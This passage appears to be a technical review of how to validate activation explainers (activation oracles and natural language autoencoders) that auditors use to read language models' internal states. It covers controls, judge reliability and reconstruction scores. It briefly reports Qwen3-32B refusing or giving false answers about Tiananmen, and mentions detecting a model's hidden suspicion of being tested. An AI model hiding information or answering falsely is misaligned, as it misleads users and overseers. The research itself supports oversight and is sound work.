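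Stable average scores don't guarantee stable readings of single activations. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Another model scored each description by using it to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Most changes to the procedure barely affected the average scores. But when the researchers drew new example texts from the same collection, the ICC was 0.18 for one target model and 0.07 for the other, and the ten best-scoring features in different draws overlapped about as often as expected by chance. An auditor who wants to know whether one model suspected a trap in one transcript needs that single explanation to be reliable, which an average over a thousand explanations can't show.

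Reliability also depends on which cases go into the study. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7% and changed only how much the graded answers differed in quality. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. If all the activations in a study come from similar texts, an explainer will have a low ICC even if its errors are small, so researchers should report the spread of the cases alongside the coefficient.

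Running each combination of activation, wording and judge only once can't separate random noise from real interactions, such as a wording that happens to suit one activation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains this problem for benchmarks. With three runs of each combination, 100 activations, three wordings and two judges, a study needs 1,800 scores. That's practical for most oracles, but repeating the training of an NLA is much less practical.

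### Checking the judge against people

A judge set to give the same answer every time may still be wrong, so researchers need human labels to check its answers. Two people should grade the same sample independently, since the judge's agreement with human labels means little if the two people disagree with each other.

Jo's procedure is a good small-scale example to follow. Jo first scored responses with hand-written text rules and dropped them when they got 20 of 32 new cases wrong. Jo then switched to a language-model judge, and decided in advance that it had to agree with human labels at least 95% of the time. The judge matched 62 of 64 labels on cases not used to tune its prompt, and it agreed with Jo's hand checks on all 20 real responses examined afterward. A second measure, of whether the model gave its answer before its reasoning, reached only 83% agreement, and Jo left it out of the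 results.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hand-graded 186 explanations for signs that the target suspected a test, and their judge agreed 97% of the time. What that is worth depends on how common the signs were, because a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people 95% of the time if only 5% of explanations deserved a flag. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two fixed raters assign categories:

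$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If the people and the judge each flag half the explanations, 97% agreement gives a kappa of 0.94. If each flags 5%, the agreement expected by chance rises to 90.5%, and the same 97% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.68. Using a related coefficient, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 when the score is used to decide whether to deploy a system.

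A judge that wrongly accepts claims more often than it wrongly rejects them can also inflate an explainer's score. In an experiment on short science answers, Zhu found that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same model to grade NLA claims. Their task was different, so the rates may not carry over. If they did, and 40% of an explainer's claims were true, the judge would accept about 46%.

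### What unreliable scores do to correlations

Researchers often look for convergent evidence by correlating two measures, for instance an NLA-based score for suspecting a test and a probe for the same thing. Random error in either one lowers their correlation. If the errors are independent of each other and of the properties measured, the correlation that researchers observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

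where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Psychologists call this attenuation. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is $\sqrt{0.48}$, or about 0.69, so even two perfectly related properties would show a correlation of only 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.35 would correspond to a true one of about 0.51.

Averaging the scores from several explanations makes the result more reliable. If the score from one explanation has a reliability of 0.6, the average over $n$ comparable explanations has a reliability of $0.6n / (1 + 0.6(n-1))$. With four explanations, the reliability is 0.86, and the highest observable correlation with the probe rises from 0.69 to 0.83. But averaging reduces only errors that differ between explanations, so if a verbalizer invents the same detail every time, the resulting error will remain in the average.

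Attenuation makes convergent evidence look weaker than it is and discriminant evidence look stronger. Explainer scores that are mostly noise will correlate weakly with everything, including the properties they aren't meant to measure. If the same judge grades both measures, their errors may not be independent, and the observed correlation can then be higher than the true one.

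## Ruling out answers that do not come from the activation

A score can be perfectly repeatable and match human labels without showing that the explainer extracted anything the target model worked out. Suppose a target model processes the words "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and a researcher gives an explainer the activations and asks which currency the text concerns. The explainer answers "the New Zealand dollar". The target may have already made this connection and the explainer may have found it in the activations, but the explainer could also have got the answer from elsewhere.

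The explainer might have recovered the words "New Zealand" from the activations and answered from those words alone, which is called text inversion. It might have used its own world knowledge to get from the country to the currency, since most explainers start as copies of the target and contain the same facts. Or it might have guessed from the question, because "dollar" is a likely answer to any question about a currency. In each case the answer is right, but an auditor learns nothing new from it, since the auditor already has the text and could ask any language model about New Zealand's currency.

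Activation oracles are especially prone to text inversion, because about 600,000 of their million training examples give them practice at recovering nearby text.

### Answering from the text alone

The simplest control is a text-only baseline, in which a language model receives the target's input and the question but no activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this control on six sets of facts that earlier work had used to evaluate explainers. The questions were about a country's currency, a dish's country of origin, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product and a star's constellation. They used Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the explainer and the baseline, and counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

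An explainer trained on the LatentQA data and the baseline both averaged 0.64. The explainer scored higher on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59), lower on dishes (0.45 against 0.58), and about level on the rest. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, even though it had 32 attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. That figure is unstable, since it rose to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel. With Ministral-8B, another open model, the baseline averaged 0.68, the trained explainer 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

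A tie like this shows that these six tests can't distinguish an explainer that extracts the target's knowledge from one that recovers the target's input. The explainer must still have got most of its answers from the activations somehow, because it wasn't given the text.

Li and colleagues checked whether the activations hold enough of the text for the second explanation to work. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15 of 32, and gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama along with the question. With the activations from every token, the rebuilt text matched the original almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts, and the ordinary copy's answers again averaged 0.64. With only one activation, the best BLEU score was 13, but the answers still averaged about 0.3, not far below Patchscopes.

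The poorer reconstructions often get the theme right and the details wrong. A phrase about a team "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". NLA explanations tend to make the same kind of mistake, so a reader can't tell from this pattern whether a verbalizer is describing what the target computed from its input or reconstructing the input badly.

When an explainer receives only a few activations, inverting them to text and answering from that text is a fairer control than answering from the full text. For example, an oracle given the last five activations of a long document might answer 30% of questions correctly, while a reader of the whole document answers 60% and a model using text rebuilt from the same five activations answers 15%. The oracle shouldn't be expected to match the 60%, because it never had the whole document. Beating 15% is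 some evidence that it used information in the activations beyond the text. But this comparison needs a good inverter, because a badly trained one would make any explainer look impressive.

### When the explainer and the target know different things

A researcher can avoid plain inversion, in which the explaining model only recovers the input text from the activation, by asking for information the input doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues did this when they evaluated their activation oracles. Even then, the answer may reflect the explaining model's own knowledge rather than that of the model that produced the activation.

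To separate the two, Li and colleagues taught the target facts that the explainer had never seen. They invented 72 people and fine-tuned the target on 500 biographies and interviews of each. These gave the person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. The target then read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the explainer had to report the facts from the activations. The trained explainer's accuracy differed greatly across the experiment's three versions.

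| Facts taught to the target | Example | Country | Music | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled between people | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Entirely made up | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers also scored the explainer's answers on the shuffled version against the typical facts, which were now wrong. Its accuracy on countries by this measure was 0.94, so it was reporting what the names suggest rather than what the target had learned about the people.

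These results call for caution for two reasons. First, part of the failure may be that the activations didn't contain the information. The target could complete sentences about the made-up people, getting 86% of countries right and at least half of every other attribute, but this doesn't prove that it had already recalled the country after reading only a name. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a probe on such activations reached only 0.18 to 0.38. Second, the 0.94 is ambiguous, because a target that has learned that one Mohammad Aziz is French may still associate the name with Pakistan, and the explainer could have read that association correctly.

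In a cleaner, reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught a larger set of made-up people to the explainer and none to the target. An explainer that reported only information from the target would have scored zero, but the trained explainer averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. The trained explainer averaged 0.24 when both models had been taught these people, so it did no worse when the target had not. Lucky guesses among ten answers must account for some of these scores, but the explainer learned which ten were possible only from its own training.

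An explainer from a different model family has trouble reading the activations, though using one may seem an easier way to get a mismatch in knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to explain Llama's activations, its accuracy was at most 0.20 on each of the six fact tasks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise reports that Qwen3-8B was better than the other models tested at predicting whether patching one of its own activations would change its answer. That advantage could come from a shared internal format or from shared knowledge, so it doesn't show where the answers come from. Teaching new facts to one of two copies of a model creates the mismatch while keeping the format nearly the same.

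Researchers can also hold the text fixed and change the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one base model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word, received the same text. A verbalizer trained on the base model gave a different answer for each copy. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the differences, because the text and the verbalizer were the same in all three cases. This is good evidence that explainers sometimes read something inside the target model, at least when training has put a distinctive concept there.

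### Cues in the question and in the test

Explainers can also take an answer from the wording of the question, or fall back on a default answer, as some oracles do with "No". Li and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding wrong suggestions to the questions. When a question about the New Zealand coin text tentatively suggested the forint, the trained explainer still answered with the New Zealand dollar, but it answered with the shekel when another question insisted that the currency must be the shekel. Leading questions like these lowered accuracy much more than harmless rewording, which reduced the trained explainer's accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average.

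A researcher can measure the effect of cues by asking the same question with the activation removed. Any remaining accuracy comes from the question and the explainer's own knowledge. But an empty input may be unlike anything in the explainer's training and could make it behave strangely. Shuffling avoids this problem by pairing each question with a real activation from a different text. A random vector of the same length tests whether the explainer responds to any disturbance of that size.

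*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) is about moving activations between models, not about explainers, but it sensibly recommends that each control in such tests isolate one rival explanation. It used random vectors to test whether any vector of the right length would be enough, and shuffled vectors to test whether any transferred activation would be enough, even one from the wrong example.

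Shuffling is most informative when researchers look at individual answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often explanations of one fine-tuned model name another model's secret word. Most words rarely appeared wrongly, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of explanations of models with a different secret. Suppose an explainer names the right word 80% of the time for both "book" and "moon", but wrongly names "moon" only 1% of the time. "Moon" is then 80 times as likely to appear when it is right as when it is wrong, while "book" is only twice as likely.

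The control should also get as many guesses as the explainer. On the shuffled people, Patchscopes scored 0.24 for favourite sport and 0.27 for favourite board game, but repeated guessing could account for much of this. An ordinary copy of Llama scored 0.19 for both without any activations when Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and counted it as correct if any answer was right.

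The layout of the test data can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a common way to grade written descriptions of features, in which a model uses the description to predict where in a snippet the feature is active. On one set of stored snippets, a rule that always guessed the middle achieved a correlation of 0.72 with the true activity, while Llama-3.1-8B, which read the descriptions, achieved 0.39. When the snippets started at random points, the rule's score dropped to zero, and Llama scored 0.19 with the right descriptions and 0.02 with shuffled ones. Llama's 0.19 is better evidence than its earlier 0.39 that the descriptions contain something useful.

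### Oracles on safety-relevant tasks

In 2026 researchers tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks closer to what an auditor would want, and many apparent successes disappeared once they added controls.

Their clearest case concerns censorship in Qwen3-32B, which has information about the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square but refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. When asked whether the model was hiding information, the oracle always distinguished sensitive topics from harmless ones. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-32B, and an ordinary copy given only the transcript did about as well on most prompts and gave more detail on some. The oracle sometimes disclosed more without activations than with them, apparently because fine-tuning had weakened the censorship it inherited. A correct disclosure in this case is therefore no evidence that the oracle got any information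 from the target's activations.

Another test used pairs of maths problems, one complete and one missing a necessary measurement. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations from those phrases. Because the words were identical, the oracle couldn't tell the versions apart by recovering them. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and never correctly identified what was missing. A probe on the same activations would help show whether they contained information that distinguished the two versions.

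The oracles also had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Across about 2,300 such moments, about 10% of their answers were both correct and specific. Excluding the cases that another language model could answer from the preceding text left about 5%. In a smaller test, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, but kept the words that supplied the activations the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before those words.

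Some results held up under the controls. The researchers nudged the target's activations towards talking like a pirate, but too slightly to change its writing noticeably. A language model that compared the texts found no difference, but the oracle detected the change. So the oracles are not just text inverters, though the successes were small-scale and the task used a strong, unusual concept that the researchers had added.

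### Explanations invented without the activation

NLA verbalizers don't receive a question, so they need different controls. A good one is to have another model write explanations without access to the activation and check whether these do as well as the verbalizer's.

Researchers used this control to test whether NLAs can reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. They gave about 900 competition maths problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B and made them answer immediately, so any working had to happen in the activations. They then read the NLA explanation at the last position before each answer. Some explanations looked promising. For example, when Gemma had to count the diagonals of an octagon, the explanation included the formula $n(n-3)/2$ and the correct answer, 20.

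However, a verbalizer could write this without reading any working from the activation, if it recovered the problem and knew how such problems are usually solved. To test this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problem statements and ten examples of the style, and asked it to invent explanations. The NLA's reconstructor then tried to rebuild the real activations from them. A single invented explanation usually did worse than the real explanation, but the best of ten did as well.

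Taking the best of ten explanations gave Sonnet an advantage over the verbalizer, which wrote only one, but the verbalizer had been trained at length to write for this reconstructor and Sonnet had not. Sonnet's invented explanations scored worse individually, which suggests that the verbalizer's contain something extra, but this could be wording that suits the reconstructor rather than a record of the model's reasoning. The result does show that a writer can reach a reconstruction score this good without access to the model's hidden reasoning.

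An explanation can seem to reveal why a model made a mistake even when it could have been guessed without the activation. Gemma had to find the smallest positive integer $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The NLA explanation mentioned pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the explanation, and when Gemma had to invent explanations from the problem and the wrong answer, 3 out of 10 mentioned Carmichael numbers.

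The researchers ran a related check on an oracle for Qwen3-8B. Given the activations from the problem text, the oracle reliably wrote out clear working that led to the right answer. It seemed to do this just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was probably solving the problem itself. Checking the cases where the target fails is an easy control for any explainer meant to report the target's reasoning.

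### What an explainer adds to the transcript

An auditor nearly always has the transcript, so an explainer has to improve on what the transcript already tells them. Psychologists call this incremental validity, the gain in predicting a criterion when a new measure joins the information already available. An entrance exam may predict university results well and still have no incremental validity if school grades predict them equally well and the exam adds nothing to the grades. For an explainer, the gain is

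$$\Delta = A(\text{transcript and explanation}) - A(\text{transcript})$$

where $A$ is accuracy, AUC or another measure of how well a reader predicts the criterion. The same reader should make both predictions, on the same cases.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured this gain with CHIVE, a procedure that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests its causes by editing the prompt. In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma's explanation wrongly gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The parameter names caused this type of error, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt but in only 1 of 30 after an edit renamed them `a` and `b`.

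Each such edit gives a claim known to be true or false, that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It couldn't run the edit itself, because that would have revealed the answer.

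On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUC was 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.810 with the oracle added, 0.808 with the NLA added and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder added. None of the tools helped when the reader was GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and the NLA reduced Gemini's AUC from 0.793 to 0.654. Results for a second target, Qwen3-8B, were similar. More queries, more token positions and an overnight search for better prompts made no difference.

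The NLA explanations contained relevant information, but the reader already had most of it from the transcript. A judge found clues supporting the proposed cause in 47% of cases where the edit mattered and 30% where it didn't. On a subset of the claims, these clues alone predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript alone. Adding the clues to the transcript prediction raised its AUC by 0.001. The explanations often described the feature the edit would change and the behaviour it might affect, but they explicitly connected the two in only 3 of the 479 cases where a connection existed.

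Sometimes a plausible explanation led the reader to a wrong answer. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the request didn't name a channel, so Gemma chose "xqc". The NLA explanations described generating examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. Gemma had actually copied a default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt, as Opus had correctly concluded when it had only the transcript.

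Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommended using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which is less demanding than choosing between them, but a text-only baseline does well here too. In the CHIVE study, Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour from four of the published NLA case studies to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the English prompts that Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, Claude Opus 4.1 listed faulty training data first in 9 of 10 samples, so the auditors might have reached that hypothesis without an explainer.

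CHIVE is a hard test for explainers in one respect, because the causes it covers are visible in the prompt, where a capable reader has a good chance of spotting them. Explainers should be most useful when the transcript leaves the cause out. The researchers acknowledge this but still regard the result as a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour. That seems fair, since there is little reason to trust a tool to link a hidden cause to its effect if it can't do so when both are visible.

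### Knowledge that the target can't report

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case where explanations do add something. They looked for latent knowledge, which they describe as knowledge a model has but can't or won't state when asked. Their test covers the age group of a blog post's author, the period when a piece of prose was written (between 1700 and 1920), and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. These facts could help a model predict the next word, but its training as an assistant probably never taught it to report them.

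The researchers collected about 2,700 documents and removed any that stated or directly implied the attribute to be named. They trained an NLA on Qwen3-8B and used it to explain activations from four to eight random positions in each document. Qwen3-8B then had to name the attribute, once from the document and once from the explanations. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, it was more accurate with the explanations than with the document. Qwen3-8B's own knowledge can't account for the difference, because the same model read both.

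The explanations come from the essay, so they can't contain more evidence about its author than the essay does. The NLA must have made some of that evidence easier to use. The natural interpretation is that Qwen infers the author's native language while reading but fails to report it when asked, and the verbalizer reveals that inference. But the verbalizer is a trained copy of Qwen, so it could have recovered parts of the essay and made the inference itself. To test this, researchers could train another copy of Qwen to write similar descriptions directly from the text and see whether those help as much.

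The result doesn't carry over to more capable models. Given only the documents, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B, which leaves little for an explanation to add. If Opus were the target, these attributes would no longer be latent knowledge, because it can state them when asked. For such models, Bazzani and Mossing suggest finding new attributes that probably help with prediction but that the model can't reliably report. Finding them gets harder as models get better at describing what they read.

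The difference between readers also helps reconcile this result with CHIVE. Explanations improved the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small model reading about itself, but not those of Opus 4.8, a much stronger model reading about Gemma and Qwen. So an explainer's incremental validity depends on which model reads the transcript. Auditors of small models can use a stronger reader, but a company auditing its most capable model may not have one. Neither experiment tested that situation.

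Bazzani and Mossing offer another possible reason for the CHIVE result. Activations may contain little information about what a model would do if the prompt were different. On their own test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, NLA scores stopped improving early in training and didn't respond to changes in the training recipe, which fits this idea.

No single control rules out every way an explainer could answer correctly without using the activation, so a study usually needs several. The table lists what a researcher can rule out when an explainer passes each control. An explainer passes by beating the baseline or by changing its answer when it should.

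| Control | What the researcher does | What passing rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Gives a comparable model the input text and the question | Anyone with the text could have answered as well | The explainer knows more than the baseline model |
| Invert, then answer | Rebuilds the text from the same activations and answers from that | Recovered text accounts for the score | The inverter was too weak |
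| No activation | Asks the explainer the same question without the activation | The question and the explainer's knowledge are enough | Text inversion |
| Shuffled activation | Supplies an activation from a different text | A default answer or a cue in the test accounts for the score | Text inversion |
| Mismatched knowledge | Teaches new facts to the target but not to the explainer | The explainer supplied the facts itself | The input text gave the facts away |
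| Same text, different target | Runs two versions of the target on identical text | Text inversion accounts for the difference in answers | The difference is unrelated to the claim being tested |
| Invented explanation | Has another model write explanations from the text and scores them the same way | A plausible guess would score as well | The wording happens to suit the scorer |
| Transcript with and without the explainer | Compares the same reader's predictions in both conditions | The explainer only repeats what this reader could infer | A stronger reader would gain nothing |

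## What a good reconstruction score shows

NLAs have a built-in check, the reconstruction score (FVE), which measures how well activations can be reconstructed from the explanations. A high FVE does not prove that the explanations are accurate, because researchers have trained an NLA that scores well even though almost everything it writes about the text is false.

### What the score establishes

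The reconstructor receives only the explanation, so an FVE of 0.7 on new activations shows that the explanations carry a lot of information about the particular activations they came from.

Matching tests confirm this. Denamganaï took activations from 40 conversations and compared each one with the vectors rebuilt from its own explanation and from the explanations of eight others. The vector from the activation's own explanation was closer in all 320 comparisons. In a similar but harder test, a researcher rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions, and the nearest activation in the pool was the original 95.7% of the time.

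The information also seems to lie mostly in what the words mean rather than in a private code. The FVE fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French.

However, much of this information may not interest an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. An auditor already has those tokens, so an FVE means more when researchers report it next to such a baseline. The information an auditor does want may also account for very little of the activation's variance. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1% of the variance, an NLA that never mentioned the suspicion would lose at most about 0.01 of its FVE.

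### Why false additions go unpunished

Training compares vectors of length one, so the squared error has a simple form:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\, h \cdot \hat{h}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation, and $h \cdot \hat{h}$ is the cosine of the angle between it and the original. A sentence in an explanation can affect the score only by turning $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ or away from it. A false sentence does not lower the score if the reconstructor ignores it, and raises it if it helps the reconstructor find the right direction.

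Training does discourage wasted space. Researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description for Qwen2.5-7B. The verbalizer learned to end every explanation with it, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. Because the sentence never changed, it gave the reconstructor no information about the activation, and it took up room in explanations limited to 150 tokens. A false sentence that varied with the activation could have survived because it could have helped the reconstructor.

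Even the pressure to use limited space well is fairly weak. When another researcher added a small length penalty while training an NLA on Qwen3-8B, the explanations became 28% shorter and the FVE hardly changed. Some of the reduction may have come from terser wording, but the result suggests that a good part of a standard explanation contributes little to the reconstruction. A verbalizer can fill that part with false claims and barely lower the FVE.

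### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

In a more revealing experiment, the researchers who tried the Carthage sentence asked Claude to write warm-start descriptions that were related to each text but false. When a text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The researchers trained one NLA from these false descriptions and a control from ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the claims that both NLAs made about 1,000 new texts. The researchers called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody knows the truth about the underlying computation.

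| | Control | Started from false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's descriptions, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE from the NLA's own explanations, after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reached nearly the same FVE as the control, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The control's explanations also became less accurate as its reconstruction improved. This was one small model with a small training set, so the exact rates may not carry over to others, but one case is enough to show that a high FVE doesn't guarantee true claims.

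The researchers suggested two reasons for the result. The first is that a few true details may account for most of the score. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the NLA continued to do so. Given a passage on exercise equipment that broke off at "exer", it wrongly described a book about exercise but quoted "exer" correctly. A claim like this probably counts as false because of what surrounds the correct fragment.

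To test this idea, the researchers trained another NLA using only the last paragraph of each ordinary description, which describes the end of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations. A separate experiment on explanations of Gemma-3-12B's activations gave a consistent result. Removing the last paragraph increased the reconstruction error far more than removing the other two together.

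The other suggested reason is that the false claims may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about legal contracts, the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which text. Paraphrasing would not expose this pattern, because rewording a falsehood or translating it into French doesn't change the kind of text it goes with. Both reasons could be right, but the last-paragraph result gives the first one more support.

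In a quick follow-up, one of the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. It quoted poorly but still reached an FVE of 0.67. Given a passage from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote an old-fashioned passage about friendship that correctly ended with "It will be better for". Descriptions and inaccurate quotations can therefore get almost the same score.

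### False claims over the course of training

Lek and colleagues found that false claims are also common in the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims they could check. The explanations were still informative, since a judge that read only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

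Lek and colleagues then trained their own NLAs on three models and graded the explanations during training. An index that combined the share of failed claims with the number of writing defects rose along with FVE. The correlation between the two was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open model from Switzerland. These correlations make the change look larger than it was, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. The share of failed claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points from an already high level after the warm start.

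Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a different result with three Claude models. Their NLAs also made many false claims, but the rate stayed roughly flat during training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting a true claim from an explanation usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld take the flat rate as evidence that training for reconstruction does not meaningfully favor accurate explanations. The rate of false claims was lower than in the open models, at least for Claude Opus 4.6, whose NLA was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details.

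Several differences between the studies could explain why the rate rose in one and not in the other:

- The models. A verbalizer built from a more capable model may be better at finding a true detail where a weaker one settles for something close.
- The warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the descriptions for the Claude NLAs, and a smaller Qwen model wrote them for Lek and colleagues. This can't be the whole explanation, because the control in the false-description experiment started from Claude's descriptions and still became less accurate.
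- The training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they used GRPO for the open models but don't name the algorithm for the Claude ones. Details of the reward matter too. In their informal experiments, dropping a logarithm from the reward improved writing quality and coherence at the same FVE.
- The grading. Lek and colleagues count a claim as failed if the text merely leaves it open, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report claims that are verifiably false. The two studies also used different judges.

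Grading alone probably doesn't explain the difference. In the false-description experiment, the judge skipped claims whose truth it couldn't determine, and the control's accuracy still fell from 21% to 7.6%. Differences in the models or the training are more likely causes, though nobody has separated their effects. Anthropic could narrow down the cause by using Lek and colleagues' judge to grade explanations from successive stages of a Claude NLA's training.

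### True information that earns no reward

The reconstruction reward can also overlook information that is true. Lek and colleagues show this with an argument that holds even for a perfect reconstructor. After reading an explanation $z$, the reconstructor must guess one vector $u$ of length one, although many activations $H$ may be compatible with $z$. Its average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H - u \rVert_2^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\, u \cdot \mu(z), \qquad \mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[H \mid z]$$

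where $\mu(z)$ is the conditional mean, the average of all the activations that could have produced the explanation. The error is smallest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, which gives

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H - u \rVert_2^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert_2$$

The length of the conditional mean is thus the only property of the explanation that affects the best possible score. Two explanations with the same conditional mean get the same reward on average, even if one rules out many more activations than the other.

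For example, suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. Without an explanation, the mean is zero and the smallest possible error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left cancel out, so the mean and the error stay the same. The explanation "right or up" also rules out half, but its mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a length of about 0.71, so the error falls to about 0.59. Both explanations provide one bit of information, but only "right or up" improves the score.

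Real activations will rarely cancel out so exactly, but an explanation will still score too low whenever it narrows the possible activations to a few that point in very different directions.

### Changing the reward with Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to reward this missing information. Its reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation:

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

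Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the mixture of activation and noise. The actual method first rescales the coordinates of $h$. The reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise. Suppose the true activation points right, but the noise moves it to a point about equally close to "right" and "up". Without an explanation, the best estimate lies somewhere between them. The explanation "horizontal" rules out "up", so the estimate moves towards the true activation and the explanation receives a reward.

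The reward adds up the reconstructor's errors over many noise levels:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2} \int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert_2^2 \, d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log \frac{a_t^2}{b_t^2}$$

In this formula, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ is low when the copy is mostly noise and high when it is mostly activation. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores about $\log 2$ (one bit) higher than an uninformative explanation. The middle noise levels contribute most of the difference between explanations, because the reconstructor can recover the activation without the text when there is very little noise and can only guess the mean when there is nothing but noise.

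Flow-NLA kept the explanations about as informative as before and reduced the share of failed claims on all three models. The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard training of Lek and colleagues. Classification accuracy is how often a judge correctly answered questions about the source text from the explanation alone.

| Target model | Failed claims, standard | Failed claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
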